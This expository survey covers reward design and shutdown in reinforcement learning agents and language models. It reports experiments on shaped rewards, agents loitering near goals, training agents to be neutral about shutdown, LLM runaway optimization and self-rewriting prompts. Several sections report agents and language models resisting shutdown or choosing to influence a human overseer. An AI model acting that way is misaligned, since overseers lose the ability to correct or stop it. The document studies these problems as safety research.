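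If the program stops adding up rewards when the bicycle falls over, the term γⁿΦ(last state) doesn't shrink to zero. For example, if the potential is 100 minus the distance to the goal in meters, an agent that falls 40 meters from the goal keeps 60γⁿ points that it should not have. The designer can prevent this by giving every absorbing state a potential of zero.

Rewarding each action by its advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available, leaves the best policies unchanged if the advantages are exact. But Marklund and colleagues describe 2024 work by Knox and colleagues in which agents that maximized learned approximations of the advantages did badly on a set of tasks.

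### What the end of an episode is worth

Many training programs stop counting reward when an episode ends, which has the same effect as the zero-reward death state in the proofs about shutdown. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) examined how this affects imitation learning, in which an agent gets more reward for behaving more like an expert. The agent has a reason to prolong its episodes if the rewards are always positive and to end them early if the rewards are always negative.

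Suppose a robot arm is two steps from finishing a job and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each expert-like step earns 0.5 points, each step spent hovering just short of the finish earns 0.4, and a crash, which also ends the episode, earns 0.2. Suppose every reward is then lowered by 1.

| Choice | Positive rewards | Same rewards minus 1 | Positive, counting steps after the end | Minus 1, counting steps after the end |
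|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in two steps | 0.95 | −0.95 | 5 | −5 |
| Hover forever | 4 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| Crash now | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2 | −8 |

The arm hovers in the first column and crashes in the second, without finishing the job in either. The last two columns treat the end as a state with its own reward, here 0.5 per step after a finish and 0.2 after a crash, before any subtraction. Finishing is then best whether or not the designer subtracts 1. Kostrikov and colleagues used a similar remedy, in which the program learned a reward for the absorbing state along with all the other rewards.

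An agent that delays ending an episode in an experiment doesn't necessarily value continuing. The programmer may just have left the end of the episode out of the sum of rewards.

### Loitering near the goal

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that treats a step toward the goal as a goal in itself. Their smallest example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point per step in the second state, a stepping stone, and earns a large prize in the goal state. It can stay in either of the first two states indefinitely. Each attempt to move on from the common state has only a small chance of success. Moving on from the stepping stone always leads to the goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

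Suppose the prize is 100 points and the chance of success is 1 percent. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one in the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and awards 5 points per step on the stepping stone instead of subtracting 1. Moving on earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying put earns 5 per step. The average-optimal agent therefore goes to the stepping stone and stays there forever. Under the original reward, it loses a point at every step, and no policy does worse. Any award above about 0.99 points, less than a hundredth of the prize, has the same effect. As in the settling proof, the agent settles on the stepping stone because it can stay there but can't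 stay at the goal.

A designer who knew about shaping might avoid this mistake, but programs often learn rewards from people's choices. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one, and the program looks for rewards that add up to more in the chosen clips than in the rejected ones. But people often choose the clip that ends in the more promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. In the example, the stepping stone is worth about 97 points more than the common state in the long run, and the goal is worth about 99 points more than the common state. A person who judges clips by their prospects will therefore rate the stepping stone almost as highly as the goal.

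Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the program has unlimited data covering all the states, the rewards it learns are these long-run values plus a constant. With longer clips it learns a mixture of reward and value, but even a mixture with just over 2 percent value keeps the agent on the stepping stone in the example. The same values would do no harm if the designer used them as potentials.

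The proof that an agent gets stuck on the stepping stone when its rewards are mixed with value covers only this three-state world. But Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. They cite agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb past a ladder to fetch a key, after which the game would end. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and didn't catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues think the behavior in *Private Eye* had a different cause, because the learned reward seemed to be high for near misses. Their explanation of the ladder behavior is convincing, but they leave testing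 it experimentally to future work.

They also apply the argument to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to switch itself off, and the learned reward gives it 1 point for each step it spends beside the switch and 10 points, once, for pressing it. With γ at 0.8, standing beside the switch forever is worth 5 points, so the agent presses it. With γ at 0.95, standing there is worth 20, so it never does. Trying to teach an agent to seek shutdown could therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival. This matters for Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking systems, because designers might well reward steps toward the switch during training. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem. If the place beside the switch has a positive potential Φ, the bonus for standing there is (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is negative.

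### Training agents not to mind when they stop

The learning method can matter as much as the reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which Leike and colleagues put two kinds of learning agent in the same gridworld, a small world of squares, where the agent could be interrupted. An agent trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, but one trained with A2C learned to resist it, a difference that a theorem starting from the reward can't explain.

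Thornley and colleagues tried to train agents of the kind Thornley proposes, which have preferences only between runs of the same length. Their main example is a gridworld with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four steps, unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent rewarded only with the value of the coins it collects should press the button every time.

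The new reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, gives the agent less for repeating a run length. The agent goes through the same gridworld 64 times in a row, and on run number i it earns, for a coin worth c,

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, and k = 2 is the number of lengths available. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, so the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before the first factor applies. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9.

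If the agent collects the best coins but always chooses a long run, its reward falls from 1 on the first run to about 0.04 on the last, and it earns about 19 points over the whole series. If it picks each run's length at random, with equal probability, its expected total is about 67 points.

The agent must not be able to tell one run from another, because an agent that could count its runs would earn about 102 points by choosing 32 long runs and then 32 short ones, without choosing randomly. Thornley and colleagues therefore keep the agent from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. They prove that under this condition, every optimal policy for a series of more than one run chooses long and short runs with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

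They measure the two parts separately. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means within reach in a run of the length it chose. An agent that collected everything in its long runs and half of what it could in its short ones, choosing each length half the time, would score 0.75. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. It is the entropy of that choice,

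−Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the lengths and p is the probability of each. With two lengths, a fair coin toss scores 1, a 90/10 split about 0.47 and a fixed choice 0.

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward. The ordinary agents averaged 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality. The agents with the new reward averaged 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, and learned to collect coins about as quickly. Both kinds came close to the best policy for their reward, though this is easier in such a small world than in most others.

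In a large world, designers won't know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by m in another gridworld, where one run length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 means the agent picks the less common run length about 11 percent of the time, so the choice stays fairly random even with a rough estimate of m.

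The training teaches agents to delay their shutdown half the time by pressing a button, which may seem an odd way to make them safe. In the gridworld each choice has a certain outcome, whereas a real-world agent would be choosing between gambles. Thornley and colleagues argue that it would be self-defeating for an agent to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run and then spend resources to make one of them more likely, and that the rest of its training would discourage this. The gridworld agents never faced such a choice, so this experiment doesn't test the claim.

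### From gridworlds to language models

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 follow-up, does test it. In the first experiments, neural-network agents trained on 976 gridworlds and were then tested on 200 they had never seen. In the unseen gridworlds, agents trained with the new reward had neutrality scores of 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, two standard training methods. Agents trained with the ordinary reward scored zero with both. The new reward also led to higher usefulness, at 0.74 with both methods, compared with 0.67 for PPO and 0.64 for A2C with the ordinary reward. In the training gridworlds, however, the agents trained with the ordinary reward were more useful. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the other agents from memorizing the training set. If so, the gain in usefulness comes from the randomness, and there may be other ways to get it.

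Some current language models have resisted shutdown when it would interrupt an unfinished task, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance. The follow-up therefore also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios, each offering a choice among a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run with a probability of 99.5 percent and Llama with a probability of 79 percent. After training, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50, and the models almost never chose a bad run, even in new kinds of task.

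The more important test used gambles in 500 further scenarios. In each, the model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score at each run length, like the robot that could give up a point to block its button. Doing so always raised the expected score, so an ordinary maximizer would always do it, while an agent of the kind Thornley proposes never would.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Scenarios where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
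|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Neither model behaved like either ideal agent before or after training. Training roughly halved the models' tendency to influence shutdown, but they still did so with an average probability of 30 or 23 percent.

In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose between influencing a human overseer and leaving the overseer alone. It chose influence 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent after training with the new reward. But a model that had merely learned to answer at random would choose influence about half the time, so the drop could have come from randomness alone. In the newer test, Qwen fell well below 50 percent, and Llama started below 50 percent and fell further, so added randomness can't be the whole explanation.

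Control scenarios point to a different problem, which is that the same reward taught two models different rules. A neutral agent should influence shutdown when doing so would raise its score at every run length. Qwen favored influencing shutdown in that case, and was nearly indifferent when it made no difference to the score at any length. Llama was reluctant in both cases, and seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone" than to the intended rule. That might not be bad for safety, but the proof about neutral agents applies only to the rule Qwen learned.

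### Language models with a level to hold

In a simple maintenance task, an agent has to hold something at a fixed level by acting when the level falls and waiting when it rises, for as long as the task lasts. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave such tasks to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in runs of 100 steps. At each step, the model read the current figures and answered with an amount to consume.

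Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. With two independent levels, they often did well at first and then drifted. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource even though its level was already too high. That level ended 227 points above the target. In another run, it ended almost 11,000 points above. Only random changes could lower a level, and in the published extracts they never lower it by more than 7 points per step. At that rate, the level in the second run would have needed over 1,500 steps to return to the target.

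The bicycle's reward favored circling, but here the model was instructed to keep each level within a narrow band. Under those instructions, an optimal agent would have consumed nothing and waited.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures runaway optimization. Their possible explanations include that models fall back on maximizing when a task becomes confusing, and that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent answers. The extracts seem to fit the copying explanation better, at least in the most extreme run, where GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and eventually more than 300 units. A maximizer that could take 300 units at step 99 would have taken them at step 31, whereas a model continuing a number series would do what GPT-4o mini did. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that their evidence concerns behavior and doesn't establish the mechanism.

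Another test had two goods with diminishing returns, so the best plan was to keep them balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its 10 units per step between them at first, but from step 11 on it put all 10 into the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other, when it could have had 615 of each. If utility were the sum of the two logarithms, this would be worth only as much as 407 of each. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one good in at least one run with the hint.

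The models also cycled through actions when they could have settled on one. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o mini spent the last steps of one run taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn, although the stock stayed at 20 and a constant harvest would have been just as easy.

*Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same tests, adds that models usually don't recover once they have drifted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their extracts to illustrate the failures and published no failure rates, so we can't tell how common the drift is. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the results show that a model can understand a bounded goal, pursue it correctly for dozens of steps and then drift away from it, which a shorter test would have missed.

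### Language models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a continuous loop with a memory and no assigned goal. Some took up long projects, and others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. What they did depended heavily on the model. A program that keeps calling a model will keep getting output from it, so the experiment doesn't show that the models preferred activity to rest.

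Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other, their conversations tended to drift from philosophy toward gratitude and spiritual themes, whatever the starting point. The exact words keep changing, so such a pair can settle only if we describe the conversation more coarsely, for example by its theme alone. Nobody gave the copies a score to maximize, so we can't say whether the drift was optimal for anything.

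In a more recent experiment, described in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts, and decide when to stop. Each began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model could draft a new version, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds. Stroganov told the models either that they had no assigned goal, that they should make themselves happier, or that they should create a better version of themselves, with "better" left for them to define. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which each model declared that it had finished.

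| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. That is clearly true of the two Claude models, which always stopped, usually within three rounds. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the other four models, which stopped in nine of 12 runs with no goal, three of 12 when told to become happier and only one of 12 when told to become better. Becoming better has no natural limit, so that goal would keep an optimal agent acting, whereas the instruction with no goal explicitly allowed stopping at once. The individual figures are rough because each combination of model and instruction had only three runs. Grok-4's three runs in the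 last column ended for a technical reason, after 18 or 19 rounds.

Given the theory, the Claude models are the more surprising case. The instructions didn't penalize another round, so an agent that maximized "better" and still had any doubt would have kept checking. But Claude Opus 4.5 stopped when it found no clear fault, after testing each version in about 14 conversations. It wrote and judged those tests itself, so it may have stopped because they were too easy.

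Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model still didn't stop. Its prompt stayed between roughly 200 and 300 words long, but about 30 percent of the distinct words were new in each round. In one round, the model replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", kept the same eight sections, and called the result a significant improvement. Judged by its sections alone, the prompt would have seemed settled.

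One possible explanation is that GPT-4o rejected under 4 percent of its drafts across all its runs, compared with 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested each version in fewer than three conversations. An agent that judges every change to be an improvement never gets a signal that it has done enough. But rejecting drafts doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44 percent of its drafts and finished in only two of its nine runs.
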